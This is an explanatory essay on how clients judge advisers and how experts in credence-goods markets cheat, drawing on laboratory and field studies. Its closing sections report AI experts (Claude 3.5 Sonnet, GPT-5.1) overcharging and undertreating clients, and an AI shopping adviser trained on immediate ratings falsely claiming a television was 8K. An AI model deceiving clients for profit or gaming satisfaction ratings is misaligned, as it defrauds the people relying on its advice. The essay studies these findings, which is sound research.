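Levy agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, and that the criteria weed out some bad advisers. But he argues that people can apply them only by relying on sources they already trust. Most people who know that climate scientists agree learned it from the news. Someone who trusts different news may sincerely apply the same criterion and conclude that the scientists are just following one another. So the criteria let people extend their trust from old sources to new ones, and this works well only if the old sources were good. The criteria are least helpful to someone who has no idea whom to trust, or who already trusts the wrong people.

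This is a strong objection to the idea that criteria can rescue people who have been badly misled, but a weaker one to ordinary clients using them. A driver may trust a motoring organisation because its fuel figures have matched her receipts, and she may reasonably extend some of that trust to the repair register it recommends. Some criteria also require very little prior trust. She can understand that a salesman earns a commission on one of the two cars without knowing anything about engines.

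### Judging an adviser by agreement with oneself

Psychologists have studied what people do when they receive a lot of advice but never learn the right answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) starts from the idea that a client can compare an adviser's answers with her own.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The client is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and they make their mistakes independently. They can agree in two ways:

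- Both are right, which has probability *ab*.
- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same.

If a client and an adviser answer yes-or-no questions, are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, and make errors independently, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A client who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. She can therefore find out which adviser is better by comparing how often she agrees with each, without learning any of the correct answers.

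The evidence accumulates slowly, because a difference of 20 percentage points in the advisers' accuracy produces a difference of only 8 points in how often they agree with her. She needs about 300 questions for each adviser before the difference in agreement is twice its standard error, compared with about 40 if she could see the outcomes. She also shouldn't mistake the agreement rate for the adviser's accuracy, since even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time.

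A layperson can't judge advisers by how often they agree with her if she is guessing, because she will then agree with every adviser half the time. If she is right less than half the time, better advisers will agree with her less often.

She can do better by paying attention to how sure she is of each answer. Suppose her 70% accuracy comes from two equal groups of questions. She feels sure about one group and is right 90% of the time, and she guesses on the other and is right 50% of the time. If each adviser is as accurate on one group as on the other, she will agree with the better adviser on 74% of the questions she feels sure about and with the worse one on 58%. That 16-point gap is twice as large as before. On the guesses she will agree with each adviser 50% of the time, so including those questions only adds noise. If she ignores them, she can tell the advisers apart after about 70 questions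 she feels sure about, or about 140 in total.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn this way. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and said which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, the participant said how confident she was, heard a recorded adviser choose a box, and could then change her answer or her confidence. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence gave no indication of whether she was right.

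Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers. Both groups saw their own overall score after each block of questions, but this couldn't show them which adviser had helped. With the groups combined, participants gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, and changed their own answers and confidence more in response to these advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups.

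In the no-feedback group alone, trust ratings leaned the same way, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for informative confidence). The effects on participants' answers and confidence were significant. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment also can't show that feedback makes no difference. It does provide fairly good evidence that people can learn something about advisers without feedback, at least on a task where their own confidence is a useful guide and they take hundreds of pieces of advice, which is far more practice than a client choosing a pension gets.

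### When the adviser shares the client's mistakes

The formula assumes that client and adviser make their mistakes independently, but people who read the same news or reason the same way often make the same mistakes. In their second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung created advisers who agreed with the participant more or less often than their accuracy would suggest. The last column of the table gives the chance, calculated from the experiment's design, that a participant's answer was right once the adviser had agreed with it. Before any advice, that chance was about 70%.

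| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Chance that the participant is right, after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 64% | 50% | 75% |

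The most useful adviser is the accurate one who often disagrees, because she rarely repeats the participant's mistakes. The inaccurate adviser who usually agrees does so slightly more often when the participant is wrong, so her agreement should make the participant a little less confident.

Participants who received no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Accurate advisers did influence their answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones, but this result was only borderline (*p* = 0.05) and agreement had the larger effect. Participants who received feedback rated accurate advisers much more highly, but they too gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

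A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, tested the use of confidence directly. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. But when the participant was right, one adviser agreed more often if she was confident, another agreed more often if she was unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. The adviser who agreed more often with unsure participants is the most useful, because reassurance matters most to someone in doubt.

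Participants who received feedback trusted this adviser most. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed when they were already confident. She was rated clearly higher than the adviser with no such pattern, but her lead over the most useful adviser could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people rely on their own confidence when they judge advisers. This can mislead a client who feels sure of something false, because she will tend to trust advisers who believe it too.

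### Confident delivery

How confident an adviser sounds can also sway a client. In the first dots experiment, participants changed their answers and confidence more when an adviser said "I'm sure" than when she said "I think", whether or not they received feedback.

Pescetelli and Yeung describe research by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), who found that confident but wrong advice damaged an adviser's reputation when feedback was readily available. Without feedback, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Advisers therefore have a reason to sound surer than they are on questions nobody can check.

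An adviser's confidence is useful if it varies with her accuracy. One adviser in the dots experiment was right only 60% of the time overall, but she was right every time she said she was sure and only one time in five when she wasn't. Someone who followed her when she was sure and did the opposite when she was unsure would be right 90% of the time, more often than by following either of the advisers who were right 80% of the time. But the client has to discover this pattern, and there is none if the adviser sounds equally sure about everything.

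### The Expert and the Charlatan

An adviser could also win trust by finding out what most people believe and repeating it. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) tested how well this works in *The Expert and The Charlatan*, a preliminary working paper from the University of Leicester. They gave 272 students eleven multiple-choice economics questions. At least 70% of the academic economists they consulted agreed on the answer to each. One question asks how likely a randomly chosen student would be to win a merit scholarship if they applied, given that 5% of applicants win it. The popular answer is 5%, but the correct answer is lower, presumably because the students who normally apply are stronger than average.

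After answering each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. In most sessions, the "Expert" had an 85% chance of giving the correct answer. The "Charlatan" always gave the most popular answer among laypeople in an earlier trial in Greece, which was correct on six of the eleven questions. Participants knew how accurate the two advisers were but not which was which, and they weren't told the names "Expert" and "Charlatan". They then chose one adviser to answer all the questions again on their behalf. Most participants earned money for correct answers.

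In the first version of the experiment, participants didn't know how the Charlatan chose his answers, and only 15% picked the Expert. It was reasonable for them to favor the adviser who agreed with them more often, because a more accurate adviser normally would. Participants were right on 47% of the questions. With four possible answers, two people who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time, if wrong answers are spread evenly. So participants should have expected to agree with the Expert, who was right 85% of the time, on 0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3, or about 43% of questions. By the same calculation, they should have expected to agree on about 34% with an adviser who was right 55% of the time and made his mistakes independently. But the Charlatan made the same mistakes as they did, so favoring agreement led most of them away from the Expert. In the Greek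 trial, an average of 63% of people had given the answers he used.

In the second version, the experimenters explained how the Charlatan chose his answers and told participants about the 63%. A participant should then have preferred the adviser who agreed with her less, unless she expected to be right more than 72.5% of the time. (The working paper puts this threshold at 60%, but its formula gives 72.5%.) The median participant thought she had answered six of the eleven questions correctly, or 55%, below either figure. Yet only 28% chose the Expert, and the increase from 15% could be due to chance.

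Perhaps the participants didn't see what the explanation implied. They may also have preferred to think that the adviser who agreed with them was the good one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Finally, participants went through the questions again, learned the correct answer after each one, and could switch advisers at any time. By the last question, 46% in the first version and 52% in the second were using the Expert. Using their models, the researchers estimated that 70% to 75% would have done so if everyone had correctly revised their beliefs about the advisers. Participants behaved roughly as if they counted each adviser's correct answers but gave the adviser they had chosen first a head start of 0.6 correct answers.

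The Charlatan did so well partly because the popular answer was wrong on nearly half of the questions. Where most people are right, an adviser who agrees with them will usually be right too. But most of the Irish drivers underestimated the cost of running a car, so an adviser who repeated their typical guess would have been wrong and still sounded sensible to many of them.

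## What advisers do when clients cannot detect bad advice

The Charlatan, a computer program, repeated popular answers whatever the consequences. A human adviser can choose what to recommend, and his choice may depend on what he earns from each recommendation and what the client can find out afterwards. Economists have studied this mostly in trades such as car repair and dentistry, where the person who diagnoses the problem usually also sells the repair or treatment.

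A mechanic can cheat the driver of a car with a leaking cooler in three ways. He can fit only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, in which case it may leak again within days. Economists call this undertreatment. He can replace the whole cooler when a gasket would have been enough, which is overtreatment, or fit a gasket and bill the driver for a cooler, which is overcharging. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour, while overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the mechanic. Overcharging becomes wasteful when drivers who fear it put off repairs or go from garage to garage.

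### A selfish mechanic

Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out the standard model of these markets, and Dulleck and colleagues later chose numbers for it so they could test it. In the leaking car example, a repair that works is worth 10 to the driver and one that doesn't is worth nothing. Half of the cars need a new cooler, which costs the mechanic 6, and the other half need only a gasket, which costs him 2. The driver sees the mechanic's prices, which must be whole numbers, and decides, before anyone has looked at the car, whether to leave it with him. If she doesn't, each of them gets 1.6. The driver knows that the mechanic cares only about money.

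With no rules, he fits a gasket in every car and bills for a cooler. The driver therefore expects a working car only half the time, which is worth 5 to her on average. She will pay at most 3, because at 4 she would do better going home. At a price of 3 he makes a profit of 1, and he would rather have the 1.6. So no repairs take place, although an honest repair would give the two of them an average gain of 6 to share.

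Now suppose she can see which part he fitted, so he has to charge the price of that part. He will fit whichever part earns him more, whatever the car needs. The table shows his best prices for each way of behaving, given what a driver who understands his motives will accept.

| Price of gasket | Price of cooler | Profit on gasket | Profit on cooler | What he fits | Driver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
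| 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 | Always a gasket | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Always a cooler | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 | What the car needs | 2 |

The driver does equally well in every row, but the mechanic earns most in the last row. At prices of 6 and 10 he makes 4 on either repair, so he gains nothing by misleading her. The model assumes that he then does the right repair. Even a selfish mechanic would choose these prices, provided drivers can work out what each pair of prices tempts him to do.

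Under liability, the law obliges the mechanic to leave the driver with a working car. He fits a gasket whenever it is enough, because it costs him less, but bills for a cooler every time. She will pay up to 8 for a repair that is certain to work. He makes 4 on average and she gains 2, just as with the honest prices. Every car gets the right part, although half of the drivers pay for a cooler they did not get. In theory, liability and visible service are equally good.

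Paying a financial adviser a flat fee instead of a commission is also meant to make his profit the same whatever he recommends. This has two weaknesses. First, checking that his profits are equal requires knowing his costs, and clients rarely know them. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) analyses a market where a major repair may cost the expert a lot or a little. Experts in that market sometimes use major treatments for minor problems, even when they are liable and clients can see which treatment was provided. Second, an adviser who earns the same whatever he recommends has no financial reason to mislead the client, but also none to work hard at finding the right answer.

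### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play experts or clients for real money over 16 rounds. After each round, clients learned what they had earned, so they knew whether the expert had solved their problem. The table covers the four versions of the experiment in which a computer paired each client with an expert at random and clients could not recognise experts they had met before. The second column of figures shows how much the players gained over what everyone would get by staying out, as a share of the most they could have gained.

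| Rule | Clients who traded | Share of possible gain | Large problems undertreated | Small treatments overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Visible service | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

People were more honest and more trusting than the model predicts. With no rules, 27% of the experts gave every client the right treatment, and nearly half of the clients took the risk of trading. But in both versions without liability, clients earned an average of about 1 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out.

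Liability worked about as well as predicted, but visible service did not help at all, mainly because experts hardly ever set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which would split the gain evenly between a client and an honest expert. But these prices give the expert a profit of 4 on the small treatment and only 2 on the large one, so he has a reason to undertreat. About 95% of the prices in the versions with visible service had this fault. Clients often accepted them anyway, perhaps because the prices looked fair.

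When experts whose service was visible set prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment, they still gave the large treatment to 40% of clients with small problems. This seems to be only weak evidence against the theory, because about 4% of the prices were of this kind and the 40% figure probably comes from about ten treatments. The experiment gives strong evidence that people don't find equal-profit prices by themselves, but very little evidence about what would happen if a regulator imposed them.

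Liability isn't a general solution to bad advice, because it helps least where the outcome is hardest to check. In the laboratory, the computer had information on whether the client's problem was solved and prevented undertreatment. A court can come close to this with a car that still leaks, but not with a pension that turns out badly after thirty years, because poor markets might be to blame. Even for the car, liability doesn't stop the mechanic from overcharging.

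### Undercover visits

Researchers can measure how often real experts mislead clients by sending the experts a patient whose correct treatment is already known. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one test patient to 180 Swiss dentists. According to The Journalist's Resource, he was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity on one tooth. Under Swiss guidelines, a dentist should not fill such a cavity, and the patient should brush regularly and have it checked again after a year. Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment.

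Some of the dentists may have sincerely disagreed with the guidelines, so the 28% measures needless treatment and only indirectly measures dishonesty. But honest disagreement should not depend on how busy a dentist is. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists who could offer an early appointment, and so probably had spare time, recommended needless treatment significantly more often. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* also reports that on standard visits, dentists recommended needless treatment less often when the patient appeared to have higher social and economic status. This is better evidence than the link with spare time because the researchers varied the patient's apparent status themselves, whereas dentists with spare time may differ from busy ones in other ways.

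Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe similar research in other trades. In one field experiment in Athens, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% asked for more than the correct fare for the distance driven, for instance by adding fake charges. More than half of the repairs American mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. In India, researchers posing as customers asked agents about life insurance. The agents commonly recommended products that raised their commissions, and as few as 5% of the recommendations were suitable.

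These figures are weak evidence of which trade is the most dishonest, because each depends on the problem the researchers chose. A dentist cannot undertreat a healthy tooth, and with a different tooth the rate might have been well above or below 28%. Advisers can also provide unnecessary services out of habit rather than greed. In a laboratory experiment, professional car mechanics did so more often than other participants, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer suggest that the mechanics may have been following rules of thumb from their training.

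The evidence that money affects advice is stronger when the incentive changes but the client's needs stay the same. Researchers in Austria took computers to repair shops and told some that an insurer would pay. They found clear evidence of fraud, mostly billing for more time than the repair took. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, doctors' choices of drug responded to the profit on each one even after the researcher accounted for patients' health.

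What the client knows may matter too. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may hesitate to recommend a needless operation to someone who would recognise it as such. But doctors and their families may be healthier, or more reluctant to have surgery, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

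The undercover visits all relied on someone who knew the right answer at the time. A dentist, for example, can examine an X-ray and say that a tooth needs no filling. But nobody can know beforehand which career would suit a test client best, so the rate of bad advice in fields like careers advice is unknown. It could be lower than among the dentists, since a careers adviser usually has nothing to sell.

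### Reputation when outcomes stay hidden

In the laboratory, the prospect of repeat business or recommendations had a limited effect on how well advisers treated clients. When clients could recognise an expert they had met before, and there were no other rules, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56% compared with 53%.

Competition did not fix this either. When clients could choose among four experts, prices fell by about two units and more clients traded. But with no rules they still achieved only 13% of the possible gain, or 14% if they could also recognise the experts. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed. Clients can compare prices much more easily than quality, so an expert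 who spends money on doing the job properly may lose clients to a cheaper one who doesn't.

Clients in these experiments at least learned whether their own problem was solved. When clients never learn this, an adviser can earn a good reputation by telling them what they already believe. Suppose a client is 80% sure that a hybrid would be cheaper for her to run than a petrol car, and thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good or useless. A good adviser's evidence points to the cheaper car 90% of the time, while a useless one guesses. Her adviser is good, and his evidence points to the petrol car. Combined with her prior belief, this evidence makes it 69% likely that the petrol car is cheaper, so he should recommend it.

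The table shows how likely the client will think it is that the adviser is good, if she takes his recommendation at face value. The last column gives the average he can expect.

| His recommendation | If she never learns which car was cheaper | If she does learn |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 34% | 50% |
| Hybrid | 60% | 31% |

An adviser looks much better by recommending the wrong car if his client will never learn the truth, but honesty is better for his reputation if she will.

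In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue that newspapers that want a reputation for quality slant their reports towards what readers already believe, and do so less when readers get independent evidence of the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast argues that if a manager judges a worker's report by comparing it with her own opinion, the worker has a reason to report what he thinks her opinion is. A client who suspects her adviser of doing this can give his agreement less weight. He is then less tempted to agree, but she also learns less when he does.

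Clients may judge an adviser by his record of recommendations, even if nobody knows which of them were right. *Experts and Their Records* (Frankel and Schwarz, 2009) shows that checking the record for the expected mix of recommendations fails to expose dishonest advisers. If half of all cars need a major repair, about half the repairs in an honest mechanic's record will be major. But if clients look for such a record, a dishonest mechanic can produce one by doing equal numbers of major and minor repairs, regardless of what each car needs.

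They find that clients do better when they favour mechanics who have recently done the less profitable repair. Suppose a mechanic earns €100 on a major repair and €60 on a minor one, and values next month's income at 90% of this month's. After a minor repair, the next client always comes to him. After a major one, there is a 93% chance that she comes, and if she doesn't, he loses the business for good. His present and future income is worth about €600 whichever repair he does, so he has no reason to lie about which one is needed.

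This solution depends on clients knowing the mechanic's profits. If he actually earns €70 on a minor repair, the same rule makes it most profitable for him to do minor repairs on every car, even those that need a major one. Frankel and Schwarz prove that when experts' profits are private, clients can't make them always truthful, although very patient experts may be truthful almost always. Like equal prices, the rule also leaves the mechanic indifferent between honesty and lying, so it works only if he chooses honesty when lying would earn him just as much.

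Concern for reputation can make an honest adviser less useful. Frankel and Schwarz describe an earlier model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which bad mechanics always replace the engine. Good mechanics want to show they are different, so at first they do only a tune-up, even when the car needs a new engine. Drivers foresee this, so none wants to be the first customer.

A very good reputation can itself lead to bad advice, according to *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016). In its model, the client learns after each recommendation whether it suited her, but not whether a bad one was due to bad luck, incompetence or a bonus the adviser earned for it. Suppose there are four options, and she expects a competent adviser to pick the right one 70% of the time and an incompetent adviser 25% of the time. If she starts out 50% confident that he is competent, one bad recommendation lowers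 her confidence to 29%. If she starts out 99% confident, it falls only to about 98%. An adviser with an excellent reputation can therefore recommend the option that pays him a bonus several times before the client doubts his competence.

Schottmüller concludes that clients should sometimes dismiss even advisers who are almost certainly competent, because otherwise advisers would have no incentive to be honest. Both sides would often be better off if the adviser could commit to telling the truth. The model leaves out advisers who are honest by conviction, and the laboratory results suggest there are quite a few. But the model still shows why a client who is confident that an adviser is competent shouldn't assume that his motives are good.

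### Paying for the part that can be measured

If a client pays her adviser for whatever she can check, the advice may get worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the reward depends on only one, the worker has a reason to move effort from the other parts to that one.

Suppose a car adviser has four hours for each client, which he can spend studying fuel costs or repairs. On either subject, the first hour of work saves the client €40, the second €30, the third €20 and the fourth €10. If he spends two hours on each, she saves €140. If she pays him a bonus for accurate fuel estimates, which she can check against her receipts, he may spend all four hours on fuel. She then saves only €100, before paying the bonus. His record on fuel improves, so he looks like a better adviser even though his advice saves her less.

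An adviser paid a flat fee has no reason to favor fuel over repairs. But a flat fee helps only if he will work carefully without a bonus. If he does as little as he can get away with, he will neglect both. A bonus does less harm when the same work improves both parts of the job, for instance if he spends it on a register that covers fuel and repairs. So a client should be most wary of paying for results when the measurable part of the job competes for time with a part that matters more.

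### Second opinions and separate diagnosis

A second opinion helps protect against dishonest advice as well as honest mistakes. If the Swiss test patient had picked two of the 180 dentists at random and agreed to treatment only if both recommended it, his risk of a needless filling would have fallen from 28% to under 8%. But this rule also makes a patient who needs a filling less likely to get one. If each dentist recognises the problem 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will recognise it only 81% of the time. The patient also has to pay for two examinations.

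Second opinions help much less when nearly everyone in a trade has the same incentive. If only 5% of Indian insurance agents give suitable advice, a client who asks two of them has about a 10% chance of hearing a suitable recommendation, and she still has to recognise it.

A more thorough remedy is to have one person diagnose the problem and another sell the treatment. A mechanic who only inspects cars earns nothing from the sale of a new cooler. Frankel and Schwarz cite several models in which this arrangement makes experts truthful, though clients may have to search more and pay for repeated diagnoses.

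There is some evidence that combining diagnosis and treatment leads to more treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe research on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, for 1999 to 2005. Doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they acquired their own scanners and could bill for the scans. Doctors who expected to need more scans may have been more likely to buy a scanner, so profit need not explain the whole increase. The extra scans may also have helped some patients. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on heart disease in which combining the two roles raised costs but, under some conditions, also improved health.

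Formally separating the adviser from the seller is not enough if the seller pays the adviser. An independent financial adviser may have no products of his own to sell, but if he earns a commission from a fund company, his income still depends on what he recommends. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research in which undercover clients found that advisers generally preferred to recommend products that served their own interests, such as those with high commissions. The client has to ask who pays the adviser and whether the payment would change if she chose something else. Separation works best for advice that need not lead to a sale, such as whether to keep the car she already has, but then she usually has to pay for the advice herself.

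### AI experts and their instructions

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, the economist Alexander Erlei used almost the same model to compare human and AI experts. Four experts competed for four clients in a single round, and experts who attracted no clients earned nothing instead of 1.6. The AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), set prices and chose treatments on behalf of a person who kept the profits, and was instructed to maximise them.

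With no rules, 66% of clients went to a human expert when only humans were available, and between 44% and 50% went to an AI expert when only AI experts were available. Clients were right to be more cautious with the AI, which always supplied the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, whereas only about 30% of human experts intended to cheat at least one client. A group of four clients earned 7.4 in total from human experts, a little more than the 6.4 they would have got by staying out. From AI experts they earned between −0.8 and 3.6, depending on which examples of earlier play the AI had received. The experts' side earned between 5.2 and 10 per group with AI experts, compared with 3.2 with human experts.

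The AI had instructions to maximise profit and the human experts did not, so this comparison cannot show that AI is naturally less honest. But AI experts also mostly cheated when Erlei had them play against AI clients without giving the experts an objective.

Equal profits are a less reliable way to keep advisers honest than the model suggests. When the service was visible, an AI expert given examples of human play set prices of 4 and 8, which give a profit of 2 on either treatment. Clients seem to have read this as a sign of honesty, and 67% approached it, about as many as approached human experts. It then gave everyone the cheap treatment, though it gained nothing by this. Removing the motive to cheat is enough only if the adviser prefers honesty when the profits are equal.

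Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions over to the AI, and most did. In some versions, the experts could choose its objective. They most often chose to maximise their own payoff or the total payoff of expert and client, while about 20% chose fairness between expert and client. Clients saw the objective in only some versions.

With no rules, 80% of clients approached an expert when they could see which objective the experts had chosen for their AI, compared with 66% when they couldn't. When the objective was visible, the share of experts who chose a profit-maximising AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose an AI that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The market's income rose from 52% to 74% of what was possible. An AI system's instructions can therefore provide the binding promise that Schottmüller's adviser cannot make.

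This result is promising, but the researcher guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one, and the AI mostly acted on it. Clients could not usually rely on either outside the laboratory. An objective can also allow behaviour that clients dislike. When AI experts were liable for solving the problem, those that maximised the total payoff overcharged in 92% of cases in the simulations with AI clients, because overcharging moves money from client to expert without changing the total. Experts also have a reason to avoid disclosure, since with no rules they earned most when they could use only a profit-maximising AI and clients didn't know its objective.

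### When the client is also an AI system

People may soon send AI systems to buy services for them. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both experts and clients. In a single round with no rules, AI clients avoided every kind of expert except those instructed to maximise the total payoff. Those experts set very low prices and lost money.

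Over 16 rounds, experts lowered their prices and most clients started to trade, but the experts did not become honest. The table compares these markets with the 2011 markets of human students, for the version in which experts competed, there were no rules, and clients could not recognise an expert.

| Experts | Clients who traded | Large problems undertreated | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
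| Human students | 73% | 73% | 5.4 |
| AI with no stated objective | 77% | Nearly 100% | 4.7 |
| AI maximising its own payoff | 67% | 100% | 3.9 |
| AI aiming for fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.4 |
| AI maximising the total payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.4 |

The AI experts' objective made far more difference than anything the clients did. AI clients looked mainly for low prices and ignored which treatment was more profitable for the expert. They also tended to choose the same expert, so each expert with any clients served about three of the four. Letting clients recognise experts reduced undertreatment by the AI with no stated objective to 87%, but made no difference to the profit-maximising AI. Letting clients see the service they received didn't help.

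The two markets were not identical, because only the human experts could earn 1.6 by not trading. The reported incomes are also hard to interpret. Clients of the profit-maximising AI reportedly earned about 2.5 per round, but at a price of 3.9 and with every large problem unsolved, they should have averaged only about 1 per treatment if half of the problems were large. The undertreatment rates are more reliable evidence, and they suggest that a client can't protect herself from a dishonest adviser just by sending a capable AI system to deal with him.

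### AI assistants that earn commissions

The same incentives would arise for an AI assistant whose operator earns money from the products it recommends. Suppose the operator receives €40 when a client buys one car insurance policy and €10 when she buys another. If she can't tell which policy is better for her, she is in much the same position as the customers of the Indian insurance agents. She could learn of the motive from a notice that the operator earns commissions, but she still wouldn't know whether the assistant would have recommended the other policy without them. Equal commissions would remove the motive to favour one of the two policies, but the operator would still earn more if the assistant ignored a third insurer that pays nothing, or recommended a policy she doesn't need.

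Tests for this problem are easier to repeat on AI assistants than on human advisers. Gottschalk and colleagues needed 180 appointments to test dentists' advice about one tooth. A researcher could ask an assistant the same insurance question thousands of times, changing only which policy pays the higher commission. If the recommendations followed the commission, she would have direct evidence of bias without knowing which policy was better. The test would miss a bias that favours both policies over cheaper ones that pay no commission, unless she included those as well. She would also need the operator's cooperation, because an outsider usually can't change the commissions or see the assistant's instructions about them.

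## Client satisfaction and early results as measures of advice

Clients often judge advice before they can see the result that matters. A driver who asks which car to buy has an opinion of her adviser by the end of the conversation. A year later she has fuel receipts and perhaps a repair bill. She learns the car's full cost only when she sells it, perhaps after eight years. Her first impression, her early results and the final result may not agree. An adviser who depends on good first impressions can improve those impressions without improving the early or final results.

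### What clients think of advice they have just received

In 2011, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advice, compared clients' opinions of retirement advice with an expert assessment. ASIC's *REP 279 Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012) covers 64 real clients who had decided to seek advice and found their own advisers. Analysts graded the advice against benchmarks they had developed with a 12-person expert group. They rated two pieces of advice (3%) as good, 58% as adequate and 39% as poor.

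InvestSMART, an Australian investment website, reports that 86% of the clients called the advice good quality and 5% called it poor. About 81% said they trusted it "a lot".

Comparing the 86% of clients who called their advice good with the 3% of advice that the analysts rated good would be unfair, because a client may reasonably call advice good that a strict analyst calls adequate. But the analysts also found poor advice about eight times as often as the clients did. The percentages imply that 25 of the 64 clients received poor advice and that only nine didn't call their advice good, so at least 16 clients thought poor advice was good.

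The analysts couldn't know how the retirements would turn out either. They judged whether the adviser had investigated the client's circumstances, addressed her needs and justified the recommendations. Advice graded as poor also failed a legal requirement that the adviser have a reasonable basis for it. These faults are good evidence of bad advice, though a client who follows it may still do well by luck.

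Clients could have noticed some of the faults themselves. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement. Peter Kell, an ASIC commissioner, said advisers need to discuss this even when the conversation is difficult. Clients may well be more satisfied with an adviser who avoids the subject.

An American audit suggests that people may trust an adviser even when they have reason to doubt the advice. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that can earn an adviser money, such as chasing recent high returns. Others, such as very cheap index funds, ran against the advisers' interests. The advisers often reinforced the profitable mistakes, and they pushed more expensive funds even on clients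 who already had cheap, well-diversified ones. Agnew and colleagues note that a large majority of the auditors said they would use the advisers they had met, although they knew that the advice had often been biased.

### Why immediate ratings reward raising a client's hopes

Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings mostly collect them right after a conversation. The rater then has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction.

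Suppose a client is considering a used car that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Buying it would gain her €2,000 if it is sound and lose her €3,000 if it is faulty. An honest adviser tells her the odds, and she walks away, perhaps a little disappointed. Another adviser assures her that the car is sound. She becomes 90% confident, expects an average gain of €1,500, and gives him a high rating. On average, however, buying the car loses her €500. Clients who rate advice at the end of the conversation therefore reward the false assurance, but they would usually penalise it if asked a year later.

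Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether this happens to AI shopping advisers, and whether later ratings prevent it. Their training data came from a simulated customer, played by a large AI model:

1. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and may also want the lowest price. She has three options but can't see their features. The adviser can, though its information is sometimes incomplete.
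2. She talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides at each whether to buy one of the options or nothing.
3. She says which store's service she preferred. With immediate feedback, she answers at once. With "partial hindsight", she first learns whether the product she bought has the feature.
4. The training makes the kind of reply she preferred more likely.

The researchers also scored how well she had done. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, it is 0.77 if she pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438.

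Each adviser was trained on 10,000 comparisons. In one version of the experiment, immediate feedback raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's actual benefit fell to −0.71, so she would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. Immediate feedback also increased satisfaction and reduced the benefit when the advisers recommended restaurants and online courses.

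In one simulated conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Two of the three options were 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and the adviser had no information about its resolution. The adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 television was 8K, and the customer chose it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

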